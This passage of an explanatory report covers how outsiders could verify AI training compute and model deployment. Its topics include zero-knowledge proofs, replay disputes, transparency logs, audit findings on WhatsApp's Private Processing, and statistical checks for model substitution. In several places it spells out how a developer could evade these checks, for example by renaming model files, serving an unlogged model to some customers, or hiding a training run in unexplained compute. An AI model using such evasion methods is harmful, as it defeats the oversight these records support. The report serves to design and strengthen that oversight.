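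The sealed room in Cankaya's system overview is a more elaborate version of the first two. It holds at least three small computer clusters from different supply chains. The developer's side trusts one, the verifier's side trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. They all receive the same data, and a result leaves the room only if all three agree. This amounts to a three-of-three threshold rule, with a forging number of three and a blocking number of one. The fast machines doing the heavy calculation never receive the developer's declared answer, so a compromised machine can't copy it. The room releases very little, perhaps only the hashes of the records that failed.

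*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, considered a similar scheme that would put special-purpose verification hardware in data centers and add a shared data center that both sides have checked and that can run private computations. The report concluded that verifying AI development in data centers appears possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

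### Proving a training run in zero knowledge

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require a sealed room, and any outsider can check it without help, but it is slow to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one fine-tuning step for a model with 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes on a data-center chip, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio held for a 90-day training run, proving all of it on the same hardware would take nearly 250 years.

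Sampling greatly reduces the computing power needed to do this for a model's answers. Cankaya's system overview gives an example of 200,000 chips serving a 13-billion-parameter model. The developer could use 100 of them to prove that about 11,000 randomly chosen requests a day were computed as declared. If no proof failed that day, one could conclude with 95 percent confidence that less than 0.028 percent of the requests broke the rules.

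Pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text, is harder because each step depends on the one before it. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose a system that would work roughly like this:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a commitment to the model's design, the training data and the starting parameters.
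2. An auditor picks random examples from the committed data. The developer performs one full training step on them and proves that it followed the committed design.
3. During training, the chips keep hashing their intermediate results, and the developer publishes the hashes as a chain. An outside device on the network between the servers hashes the messages they exchange.
4. The auditor picks a step and some of the numbers in it at random. The developer loads the stored parameters, runs the step again on ordinary chips, and proves that these numbers match the published hashes and follow from the declared calculation.

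The proof takes relatively little compute because it covers only the sampled numbers. If 1 percent of the numbers in a result are wrong, a sample of 4,605 numbers has about a 10^−20 probability of missing the error, by the same formula as before.

In this design, each proof can also carry a running total of operations and show that it is still below a declared limit. A developer could then prove that its declared run stayed under 10^26 operations without revealing the model's design. The total would come from the calculation itself, so nobody would have to estimate chip utilization, as they would with power meters or cloud bills.

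Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the system would add about 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B, and that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. They haven't measured the system as a whole. They list 13 open problems and consider a proof of backpropagation, the part of training that calculates how to adjust each parameter, the riskiest. They say nobody has demonstrated one for even a million parameters. Existing systems can prove small adjustments to much larger models, but only after converting the calculation to a kind of arithmetic that AI chips don't use. If the problem can't be solved, the whole protocol would need a redesign.

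The base design also leaves out reinforcement learning, training across several data centers, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Since companies now use all of these, 36 months seems optimistic for a system that could cover a typical frontier model.

Outside recorders would still be needed even with a perfect proof. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues explain that a developer that supplied all the commitments could make up a consistent set for a training run that never took place. The device on the network ties the proof to traffic between real machines. For full assurance, they want the auditor to own that device.

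### When one honest checker is enough

When two recorders disagree about a past event, there is often no way to settle who is right, so a threshold rule counts signatures. But if anyone can repeat a computation and get exactly the same result, one honest checker can refute a false record, however many others have signed it.

Cryptographers call this refereed delegation. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, apply it to AI training. Suppose a developer declares the starting parameters, the data and the settings of a training run, and publishes a hash of the final model. A checker repeats the run and gets a different hash. The referee can't afford to train the model, but can still find out who is wrong:

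1. Both sides send hashes of the checkpoints they saved along the way. They agree at the start and disagree at the end, so there is a first checkpoint where they differ.
2. Both re-run only the stretch before that checkpoint and save more frequent ones. They repeat this until they have narrowed the dispute to one training step.
3. Both list every operation in that step with hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation on which they differ.
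4. If they agree on its inputs but not its output, the referee performs that one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and sees which side got it wrong. If they disagree about the operation or its inputs, the referee can settle the matter from the hashes and the declared design.

With 20 checkpoints at each level, each side re-runs less than 6 percent of the training to resolve the dispute. The referee's single operation takes about a hundredth of the compute needed to run the model.

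Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, describe a similar procedure in which an auditor retrains the model and a judge settles the dispute. They call it "optimistic" because, like a dispute-based oracle, it starts by accepting the developer's result. A developer that does not reveal a hash in time fails the audit.

Refereed delegation avoids the trade-off between forging and blocking. With seven checkers, the referee accepts a false result only if all seven collude with the developer. A dishonest checker can raise a false objection, but the referee will reject it, so it causes a delay at most. This assumes that the referee is honest, which is easier to arrange than an honest majority because other people can repeat the one small operation in dispute. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require even one honest checker, because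 a skeptic can verify it alone.

The main drawback is that a checker has to repeat the whole training run. At the prices used earlier, repeating a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million. A cheaper option is to divide the run into, say, 1,000 segments between saved checkpoints and repeat 60 chosen at random. This would cost around $8 million and, if 50 segments are false, would have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one of them.

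A clever developer would confine its false reporting to one segment. The developer that reports 8 × 10^25 operations for a run of 3 × 10^26 could report 999 segments truthfully and hide the remaining training in the last one, where the parameters would change far more than the declared steps could explain. A random sample of 60 segments has only a 6 percent chance of including that one, so checkers should also rerun the segments with the largest changes. An older method called proof-of-learning does this, but researchers have found ways to fool it, partly because it accepts approximate matches. It accepts them because two machines running the same computation often don't get exactly the same numbers.

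### Why two honest machines can disagree

Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals when it adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00 first, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and then rounds 1.008 up to 1.01.

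An AI chip splits long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different chips split them differently. Their results therefore differ slightly, and these differences build up over a training run. Srivastava and colleagues trained an image classifier on three types of NVIDIA chip with the same software, the same random seed and the settings meant to make results repeatable. The three models had accuracies of 89.9, 90.2 and 90.7 percent.

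An honest checker using a different chip could get slightly different results from an honest developer's. Their hashes would then have nothing in common, and the developer would seem to have lied. If the rule allows small differences, the dispute no longer ends with one operation that is plainly right or wrong. Somebody has to decide how large a difference to accept, and the parties must again rely on votes or on a tolerance that a dishonest developer can exploit.

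In one of several approaches to this problem, Srivastava and colleagues have the developer and the auditor both calculate with extra digits and then round. The developer also records which way it rounded in close cases, so that the auditor can round the same way. They got identical results on all three types of chip, but their models had only 23 million and 117 million parameters.

Arun and colleagues wrote software that does the additions in a fixed order, so different chips give the same result. The software increased the time to train a model with about a billion parameters by 67 percent on one chip and 374 percent on another. It works only when a single chip runs the whole model.

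Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that developers may not need to slow down inference (running a finished model) to make it verifiable. Ordinary software gives exactly the same numbers every time if five things stay the same: the type of chip, the model's parameters, the software versions, the way the work is divided among chips, and the number of requests the chip processes together. Only the last of these keeps changing, so the developer has to log one extra number for each pass through the model. The only randomness Cankaya found came from a few routines in which parallel units add to the same total in no fixed order, and modern software rarely uses them.

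The checker doesn't need the same kind of chip as the developer. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor, and it reproduced every bit of a pass through a model with 4 billion parameters. Rounding errors can then serve as evidence of which hardware and software produced an answer. But the program is slow, and Cankaya hasn't optimized it yet.

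*Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) worked out the order of additions in NVIDIA's unpublished matrix software and matched its results bit for bit on three recent chips, including the GB300. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) instead uses whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order. Its software gives identical results on ordinary processors and graphics chips, but developers would have to convert their models to use it.

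Exact replay of a model's answers now looks practical, but training is further behind. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that making training exactly repeatable slowed it by 1.6 to 8.2 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips. When developers split individual matrix multiplications across chips, as they often do for the largest models, the existing repeatable settings cut communication speed between the chips by 64 to 89 percent. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) still lists how best to validate training through disputes as an open research question.

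### Which entries still need votes

Exact replay can settle whether a certain model gives a certain answer, or whether the declared data and settings produce a certain set of parameters. Recorders have to be present to establish facts about events that can't be rerun, such as whether the data center held 20,000 chips on Tuesday, whether somebody unplugged a tap for an hour, or when a hash arrived. If the recorders' accounts differ, the record needs a threshold rule.

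A useful record would combine both methods. An entry might state that a training run started on March 1, used 43.2 million chip-hours and produced a model with a certain hash. Several recorders would have to agree on the date and the chip-hours, while one honest checker could refute a false account of how the model was produced. The second premise, that honest recorders see the event itself, therefore matters mainly for the physical facts, because an honest checker can verify the calculation if it can get the data and repeat the work.

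A replay shows that the declared calculation produces the declared result, but the evidence that it ran on a particular cluster in a particular week comes from the hashes that recorders collected at the time. If the recorders colluded with the developer to collect false hashes, a replay could confirm a calculation that took place somewhere else.

### What the developer still has to store

Recorders hold only hashes, so a replay is possible only if the developer keeps the data behind them.

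A developer whose model serves customers would have to keep their requests and the model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate an upper limit on the storage needed for a data center with 100,000 chips that produces 200 million tokens a second. The developer would store about 1,260 petabytes a year, and the recorder up to 200 petabytes of hashes. Hard drives for the developer's share would cost about €22.5 million at early 2026 prices, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center. The estimate assumes that every token travels in its own 200-byte package, so sensible packaging and compression could reduce the storage needed by several orders of magnitude.

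The pieces can't be too small, though. If each hash covered only one token, the recorder could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and find the one that matches, just as someone with a laptop can guess a short compute figure from its hash. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each package or hashing many packages together.

For training, the developer has to keep enough to restart the run from any point an auditor might choose. One copy of the parameters of a 405-billion-parameter model takes about 810 gigabytes, so storing a copy for each of 100 consecutive steps takes 81 terabytes, and doing so for every step of a 500,000-step run would take about 400 petabytes. The developer can instead save occasional checkpoints and everything needed to repeat the steps between them, including the order of the data, the random seeds and the software versions. This saves space,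 but it works only if the developer can repeat its own training exactly.

Keeping the data secret may be a bigger problem than the expense, which looks manageable. The developer would have to keep private conversations for as long as a recorder could ask about them, even if customers wanted them deleted. It would also keep many intermediate copies of a valuable model, each worth stealing. A shorter storage period would reduce both risks, but a lie that came to light after the period ended could not be checked by replay.

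## Logs of deployed models that others keep

A recorder's hashes are useful only if nobody can secretly replace one later. The argument's third premise requires this, and also that every reader gets the same record. Existing technology supports this premise better than the other four. Browsers have relied on that technology for years to check website certificates, and Meta uses a simpler version for AI features in WhatsApp.

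Whoever holds the signing key can sign a different record later, so a signature alone isn't enough. A reader who kept the old copy could prove the change, but would have to store every version and compare them line by line. An append-only log lets readers check for changes with much less work.

### A log with four entries

Suppose a developer's log has four entries, e₁ to e₄, each stating which model and software went into service and when. The log's operator hashes each entry to get h₁ to h₄. It then hashes these in pairs, and hashes the two results together:

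h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂)

h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

This structure is a Merkle tree. Changing one comma in e₂ changes h₂, and therefore h₁₂ and the root. The operator signs a statement, called a checkpoint, that contains the root and the number of entries.

To prove that e₃ is in the log, the operator sends the reader h₄ and h₁₂. The reader hashes e₃ to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, and combines h₁₂ with h₃₄ to get the root. If the result matches the signed root, e₃ is in the log. The reader doesn't have to see the other three entries. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to this inclusion proof, so the proof for a log with a million entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

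A consistency proof shows that a new version of the log extends an old one. Suppose the reader saved the root H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃) when the log had three entries. After adding a fourth, the operator sends h₁₂, h₃ and h₄. The reader recomputes the old root from h₁₂ and h₃, and the new root, H(h₁₂ ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄)), from all three. If both match, the first three entries are unchanged and in the same order. If the operator had altered e₂ in the meantime, it couldn't find hashes that fit both roots.

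These proofs expose changes to a log but don't prevent a split view. If the operator kept separate logs for regulators in Brussels and Sacramento, each log would pass every test, and the regulators would discover the deception only by comparing roots.

### Why Chrome wants more than one log

When a browser connects to a bank's website, a certificate confirms that the encryption key belongs to the bank. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and a careless or hacked authority can issue one to an impostor. Certificate Transparency is a system for exposing such certificates. The authority submits each certificate to public logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to adding the certificate. The bank can watch the logs for certificates in its name that it never ordered.

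Browsers enforce this by rejecting certificates that lack timestamps. When the timestamps are inside the certificate, as they usually are, the *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires them from two logs if the certificate lasts up to 180 days and from three if it lasts longer. At least two of the logs must have different operators. Chrome identifies operators from a list that Google publishes daily, and stops enforcing the rule if its copy is more than 70 days old. This exception avoids locking users out of the web, but a developer could exploit a similar one in a deployment log by blocking updates.

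Until 2022, Chrome required one timestamp to come from a log that Google ran. This gave Google a veto, since no certificate could satisfy Chrome's policy without its signature. O'Brien (2022), in *Chrome CT Policy Update*, explained that Google introduced the rule for stability and reliability when nobody had much experience of enforcing the system across the whole web. By 2022 the logs worked better, Chrome could check whether their operators kept their promises, and Google could respond quickly when a log had problems. Google dropped its special role but kept the requirement for two operators, in case one company had an outage across all its logs or stopped running them.

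Like the hundred recorders who signed the developer's midnight file, the operators of certificate logs make a certificate public without checking whether it is genuine. That is enough for websites because the bank knows which certificates it ordered and can spot any others in the log. Outsiders have no such list for an AI company's models. If a developer logs version 4 of its model and serves version 5, they can't tell from the log alone, so something else has to connect the log to the software that is running.

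### Witnesses

A signed timestamp is only a promise to add an entry. According to the engineer Filippo Valsorda, newer logs have the user's software check an inclusion proof instead, and they protect better against split views because outside parties called witnesses sign their checkpoints.

A witness stores the last checkpoint it signed for each log. When the log grows, the operator sends the witness a new checkpoint and a consistency proof. The witness signs the new checkpoint only if the proof shows that the new version extends the old one. A reader's software accepts a checkpoint only if enough witnesses have signed it. Transparency.dev, a site for people who build such logs, describes this as giving all users the same tamper-resistant view of the log's history.

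A split view then fails for the same reason that an oracle network can't accept two results in one round. If the rule requires five of seven witnesses to sign and at most two are faulty, two conflicting versions of the log can't both get five signatures.

Having witnesses sign a log's root is probably the best use for a threshold rule in verifying compute and deployment records. Honest witnesses all see the same root, so they don't need a median or a tolerance for measurement error. A witness doesn't need access to the data center and only has to store a few dozen bytes for each log. It doesn't have to read the entries, which may be confidential, so its signature doesn't show that any entry is true.

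Slides for a working group of the IETF (2024), which sets many internet standards, describe checking entries as a separate job for monitors, such as a bank that watches for certificates issued in its name. Monitors and customers' software have to accept signatures from some of the same witnesses. Otherwise, the log's operator could show each side a different version of the log, and no witness would see both.

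### How WhatsApp uses a log

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta can't read them. This makes it hard to offer AI summaries of long chats, because the language model runs on Meta's servers. When Meta (2025) announced its solution, Private Processing, it said that independent security researchers would be able to verify the system continuously. *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (Meta, 2025), a white paper that the company updated on October 20, 2026, gives the technical details.

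1. Before Meta puts new software into service, it sends a hash of the software to Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company. Cloudflare adds the hash to a log and signs it, together with the time and a serial number called an epoch. Meta does the same for model files and for system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave.
2. The software runs in a virtual machine that an AMD processor encrypts and isolates from the rest of the server. As the machine starts, the processor hashes its software, and it later signs an attestation that includes the result. Anything the machine loads afterward, such as a model, must match a hash that Cloudflare has signed.
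3. A phone that wants a summary sends the server a random number. The server returns an attestation that includes this number, which shows that the attestation is new, along with Cloudflare's signatures.
4. The phone checks the signatures and expiry dates and makes sure that none of the software is on a list of withdrawn versions. If any check fails, it doesn't send the messages. The server that receives the request makes similar checks on the servers that run the models.

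The log lists which software may run, the attestation identifies the running software, and the phone compares the two. The midnight file lacked this connection. Users can also record their sessions and export a report with the attestation, Cloudflare's signature and the epoch. A researcher could collect these reports from many phones and compare them with the log.

Outsiders can't inspect everything that the log records as a hash. Meta lets eligible researchers examine the programs, the lists of withdrawn versions and the identities of authorized servers, but it keeps the models and system prompts private. The log may therefore show that Meta replaced a model in March but not how the new one differs.

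A hash of a secret model can still be useful. If Anthropic's test server and public service had both supplied attestations with the same model hash, METR could have confirmed, without a copy of the model, that it had tested the same version of Claude Mythos 5.1 that Anthropic released.

### What the reviewers found in the log

Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to review the system before launch. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of high severity. Meta resolved 16 before launch and partly resolved four, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). Meta chose not to fix the other eight, which were informational or of low severity.

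Of those eight, finding 27 bears most directly on the third premise. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) explain in the full review that Cloudflare signs each epoch separately, and nothing in one epoch depends on the one before. Cloudflare could give one researcher hash A for epoch 300 and later give another researcher hash B for the same epoch. To notice, the second researcher would have to compare every epoch with the first researcher's copy. If Cloudflare and Meta colluded, they could rewrite the log's history even if both had been honest at first. The two signatures for epoch 300 would prove that somebody had cheated, but only if somebody had kept the older one.

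As a simple improvement, Hess and colleagues suggest computing the log's next hash as H(d ‖ t), where d is the current hash and t is the entry for the next epoch. Two people with the same latest hash would then know that they had the same history. For the longer term, the reviewers recommend a Merkle tree. They rated the finding as merely informational because collusion between Meta and Cloudflare was outside the review's scope.

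Meta replied that an attack would require two separate companies to work together, and that future versions would let outsiders verify the log cryptographically instead of trusting a third party. The white paper of October 2026 still describes "a simple log maintained by a third party" that isn't based on a Merkle tree. The paper's table of threats says the phone checks an "inclusion proof", but the detailed description is of a check on Cloudflare's signature, which is closer to the signed promise in Certificate Transparency than to a Merkle proof.

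So this log meets the third premise only if we trust Cloudflare. It also has only one outside recorder, whereas Chrome requires two operators even for an ordinary website. Cloudflare could probably also veto the service by refusing to sign the list of withdrawn versions for a day, because phones need a valid list and its signature expires after 24 hours. Meta could fix much of this by chaining the epochs and having phones require signatures from several witnesses.

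Two other findings concerned how phones checked log signatures. Cloudflare keeps separate logs for different purposes, but phones didn't check which log a signature came from (finding 20). An engineer at Meta could have put malicious software in a test log that nobody watched, and phones would have accepted it. Signatures also never expired (finding 21), so an engineer could have brought back an old version of the software with a known security hole. Meta resolved both issues. Phones now accept signatures only from certain logs, and in the version Trail of Bits checked, signatures for the virtual machine's software expired after three weeks.

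Finding 19 was rated low severity, but it matters more than that for a record of models. Meta hashed a folder of private files by hashing each file in alphabetical order and then hashing the list of results, leaving out the file names. Suppose a folder contains version 5 of a model in a file called "a-spare" and version 4 in a file called "model". Reviewers see that the server loads "model" and ignore the spare. An engineer then renames version 5 to "model" and version 4 to "z-spare". The contents are still in the same order, so the folder's hash doesn't change, but the server now loads version 5.

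The review's opening summary counts this issue as resolved, but its detailed results list it as unresolved. Meta replied that its private files can't contain code that runs on the server, and that code reviews and access controls make the attack harder. That reply addresses the danger that a malicious file could steal users' messages, but it doesn't help a regulator who wants to know which model is running. Hess and colleagues propose packing the folder into a single archive, names included, and hashing the archive.

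Finding 18 is about what researchers can learn from the software Meta does release. Ideally, they would build each program from published source code and check that its hash matches the one in the log. They couldn't do this with Meta's software, and one changed instruction in one program might be enough for a backdoor. Hess and colleagues imagine an engineer who alters the startup program so that it compares only the first 4 bytes of a 32-byte hash. The altered program would pass normal tests, but the engineer could then search for malicious software whose hash begins with the same 4 bytes. Meta has since automated its builds and now records where each component came from, but outsiders still couldn't fully reproduce the software when Trail of Bits checked the fixes.

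A second security company spent 115 person-days on a separate assessment (NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025)). Both reviews recommended working toward fully reproducible software, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. Both also concluded that the system's security ultimately depends on trusting Meta not to collude with its partners.

### How far the attestation can be trusted

The log is useful only if the attestation reliably connects it to the running software. Before Trail of Bits reviewed Meta's system, its virtual machines loaded some configuration settings after the processor had measured the software. An engineer could have used one of those settings to load malicious code, and the attestation would still have looked valid. The system also didn't verify attestations from the NVIDIA chips that run the models, so a fake device could have replaced a real one. Meta fixed both problems.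 Trail of Bits describes the weaknesses it found as implementation mistakes rather than basic flaws in the approach, but expects other companies to make the same mistakes.

The problem of Meta owning the hardware is harder to fix. Researchers have published cheap attacks that extract the signing keys from two older generations of AMD processors by disturbing their voltage. Anyone with such a key can sign an attestation for software that isn't running. Meta now has Cloudflare log the identity of each authorized processor, which would help outsiders spot one whose key is publicly known to have leaked, but they can't tell whether Meta has secretly extracted a key. The review concentrated on rogue insiders, who would have to get past Meta's guards and cameras, whereas a regulator would also have to consider cheating by Meta itself, which employs those guards.

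The phone's software has a similar problem, because Meta writes both WhatsApp and the software that WhatsApp is supposed to reject if it isn't logged. Google, by contrast, usually has no stake in whether Chrome accepts an impostor's certificate for a bank. Researchers can study WhatsApp and might notice if an update removed the check. An AI developer's log would be stronger if the checking program came from the developer's customers, or from a phone maker with no stake in the developer.

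Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, resembles Meta's system. An iPhone sends requests only to servers whose attested software appears in a public append-only log, and Apple publishes that software for researchers to inspect. But Apple runs both the servers and the log. Google's Private AI Compute, announced in 2025, runs Gemini models on attested hardware to keep users' data private.

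These systems protect certain phone features, and most business customers of AI developers have nothing comparable. Anthropic and OpenAI don't document any service that runs their models in attested machines, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), and neither Google's main cloud service for Gemini nor Amazon's equivalent offers customers that option. The paper argues that companies could adapt existing hardware to comply if a regulator required such a service within two or three years.

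### What the log leaves out

Private Processing's log covers only part of a deployment record. It identifies the software and the model and limits when they could have run, because each signature has a date and expires. But an entry only permits a model to run, so Meta could log a model and never use it.

The log also doesn't record how many requests the software answers. It doesn't identify customers either, because Meta deliberately designed the system so that it can't link a request to a user. The list of withdrawn versions shows that Meta withdrew something, but not what went wrong or whether anybody was harmed.

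Internal use may be the most serious gap. The log works because phones won't use software that isn't in it. A company's own engineers can run a model on another server using their own programs, which don't have to check the log. AI developers often use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and a log that depends on customers' software will never show this use.

In the midnight file example, version 5 secretly answered 15 million requests. If customers' software had required a logged model, the developer would have had to log version 5 first, and everyone would have known that an untested model was in service. The log still wouldn't have shown the 15 million requests. The 5 million requests from the government customer could also have stayed hidden if that customer's software didn't check the log.

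A log with an entry for each answer would at least show how many answers a model gave. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a blockchain-based system in which the machine's operator signs and publishes a receipt for each request, with hashes of the input and output. If someone challenges an answer, verifiers run the request again on the same type of chip. Anyone could count the receipts, though an operator could still answer some requests without issuing one.

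The anonymity in Private Processing also helps auditors. Requests reach Meta through another company's relay, which hides their origin, so Meta can't easily recognize an auditor's request and send it to a better-behaved model. A developer could easily do this if its customers logged in by name.

### Checking the answers instead of the server

If a service doesn't provide attestations, an auditor can still test whether its answers come from the declared model. Some mismatches are innocent. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that degraded its models' answers for weeks before anyone found it, sometimes inserting Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts. The paper also mentions a check on companies serving the open model Kimi K2, some of which matched the reference version's tool use only 61 to 72 percent of the time.

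Their main method, Token-DiFR, relies on how language models choose tokens. A model scores every possible next token. The software adds a random number to each score and chooses the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so anyone with the same seed can regenerate them.

Suppose the model scores "river" at 5.0 and "stream" at 4.6, and the random numbers are 0.1 and 0.8. The totals are 5.1 and 5.4, so the answer contains "stream". An auditor with the same model and seed but a different chip might get scores of 5.01 and 4.59. The totals are then 5.11 and 5.39, and "stream" still wins. If the company had returned "river" instead, the auditor would record a gap of 0.28. Rounding differences between chips produce a few small gaps, while a different model produces more and larger ones. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens, capping each gap so that one odd token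 can't dominate, and raises an alarm if the average is higher than rounding differences normally produce.

The auditor can feed the finished answer through the model in one pass instead of generating it again one token at a time. This often processes tokens three to five times as fast. When the company is honest, over 98 percent of tokens match exactly.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens for each setup. To cut costs, a company might store a model's parameters in 4 bits each instead of 16. Token-DiFR detected this within 300 tokens, about a page of text, with a score above 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A subtler shortcut, storing the model's working memory in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

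The smallest changes sometimes went undetected. When the auditor had to accept several types of chip as legitimate, the basic test couldn't reliably tell whether the largest model was running at a temperature of 1.0 or 1.1 (temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words). The test could tell them apart when the auditor used the same setup as the company. Cankaya argues that statistical tests like this can limit but not eliminate what a company hides among small numerical differences, which is a reason to prefer exact replay where the company logs enough detail.

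A simpler test measures the average probability that the auditor's copy of the model assigns to the company's answers. It needs no shared seed, but a dishonest company can defeat it by adjusting the temperature until the average looks right. Karvonen and colleagues tested this attack, and Token-DiFR still detected it.

In a related method, Activation-DiFR, the company saves a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal calculations for each token. This method can detect the 4-bit shortcut from two tokens and needs no shared seed. The fingerprint shows that the declared model processed the text, but not that it wrote it. A company trying to save money gains nothing from exploiting this, because it would still have to run the expensive model. But a developer hiding an untested model might accept the extra expense. It could generate the answer with version 5, then run the declared version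 4 over the finished text to make a valid fingerprint. Token-DiFR is therefore the safer choice for checking deployment records.

Both methods require a copy of the model, so outsiders can use them for open models but not for Claude or GPT. For ordinary requests, Token-DiFR also requires the company to share its seeds and how it picks tokens. An auditor could avoid needing this information by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness, but then a dishonest company could serve the declared model only for temperature-zero requests.

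For secret models, the auditor could run Token-DiFR in a sealed room like the one for replaying requests. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes another method, in which the company records the numbers that pass between blocks of the model's layers, along with their hashes. The customer picks a block, and a protected area of a processor loads it, repeats that part of the calculation and compares the results with the company's record. The customer can check an answer this way without seeing the model, but must trust the protected hardware.

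### Tests that need no copy of the model

Outsiders can also recognize a model by its answers to simple questions. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, a language model tends to give some numbers more often than others, and which numbers these are varies from model to model. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for random numbers, colors, animals, cities and the like in four languages, at a cost of 21 cents per model. With the full set of questions, a test could be set to wrongly reject 7.3 percent of genuine models and wrongly accept the same share of impostors. With about 120 short questions, both error rates were 10.6 percent.

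The substituted models in this test were mostly quite different from the originals, so distinguishing two versions of the same model would probably be harder. The auditor also needs reference answers from a source it trusts. For an open model on a reseller's website, the original developer can supply them. When the developer is the suspect, an evaluator could collect them while testing the model before release, then ask the public service the same questions after release. METR could have done this with Mythos 5.1 at very little cost.

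An honest company can fail such a test by changing its settings. *CertClaim* (2026) criticizes existing tests for comparing a service with only one reference setup, which makes a new system prompt look like a new model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a test that needs 250 requests and often detects a complete swap of the model, but can also reject an unchanged model whose settings have changed. A failed test is therefore a reason to investigate, and a log that included system prompts and settings would help.

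*API-TAIL* (2026) points out that substitution is hardest to detect when a company uses another model for only a few requests. In the midnight file, version 5 answered 30 percent of the requests listed under version 4, so an auditor sending 250 requests would get about 75 answers from the wrong model. If the share were 0.1 percent, there would be a 78 percent chance that none of the 250 answers came from version 5, and a single one would hardly affect the statistics. If the developer used version 5 only for a particular customer, an auditor could send a million requests without reaching it.

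## Showing that nothing was left out

The argument's fourth premise, completeness, is that nothing is missing from the record. Such claims are hard to prove. Even if none of an auditor's requests reach version 5, version 5 could still be running for somebody else. *Verification for International AI Governance* points out that a country can show that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but has no equally simple way to show that it lacks one.

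Votes can support the claim that a training run used 8 × 10^25 operations, because seven recorders with their own instruments can all measure the same run. But the claim that there was no other run covers every place where one could have happened. If all seven recorders work in one building, the most they can honestly sign is that they found no other run there. Adding recorders to that building would make this narrower claim more reliable, but it wouldn't show whether a run happened elsewhere.

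Suppose the developer has seven buildings and each of the seven recorders moves to a different one. The record now covers all seven buildings, but each has only one recorder, so bribing that recorder is enough to hide a run there. Applying a five-of-seven rule in every building would take 49 sets of instruments and still wouldn't cover an eighth building the developer never mentioned.

A cheating developer can hide work in a known data center or use an undeclared one. Baker and colleagues reason that it will choose whichever is less likely to get it caught, so checking one thoroughly doesn't make up for neglecting the other.

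### Accounting for a whole site

The main method for known data centers is compute accounting. Recorders estimate the total computing a site did, subtract the declared work they have verified, and check whether the remainder is large enough to matter.

Take a site with 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 percent utilization for 90 days. By the usual formula it does about 3.1 × 10^26 operations. The account might look like this:

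| Use | Share of the total | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Training model M | 45% | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| Serving customers | 30% | 9.3 × 10^25 |
| Experiments | 17% | 5.3 × 10^25 |
| Unexplained | 8% | 2.5 × 10^25 |

Explaining 92 percent of a site's computing sounds thorough. But the other 8 percent is two and a half times the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the developer could have trained a whole extra model that the law presumes to be risky. To rule out a hidden run of T operations at a site that does C operations in total, the unexplained share u has to satisfy

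u < T / C = 10^25 / (3.1 × 10^26) ≈ 3.2 percent.

The limit would be 32 percent for California's threshold of 10^26. The same account can therefore rule out a hidden run above that threshold, but not one above the EU's.

The share of operations that can go unexplained shrinks as the total grows. Over a full year the site does 1.26 × 10^27 operations, so the unexplained share must stay below 0.8 percent. Checking each quarter separately doesn't avoid this, because a developer could leave 3 percent unexplained in two consecutive quarters, do half of a training run in each, and train a model using 1.9 × 10^25 operations. Recorders would have to carry the unexplained amount forward from one quarter to the next.

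Even 3.2 percent may be too high, because hidden work could be more efficient than the rest. Recorders can measure chip-hours well, and the site has 216 million of them in 90 days. At 60 percent utilization, a run of 10^25 operations needs only 4.6 million chip-hours, or 2.1 percent of the total. In 8-bit format, it might need half that.

If recorders can verify the computing done for customers only to within 10 percent, the developer could also overstate it by about 9 × 10^24 operations and use the difference for something else.

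Baker and colleagues describe a subtler trick. Suppose the power readings from one server fit either 100 units of job A or 200 units of job B, and the readings from another fit either 200 units of A or 100 of B. The developer declares 100 units of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second, but actually ran 200 units of B on the first and 200 of A on the second. The declared account fits the power readings but omits half of the work. To prevent this, recorders could reject any account in which swapping the jobs between servers would have produced more of both.

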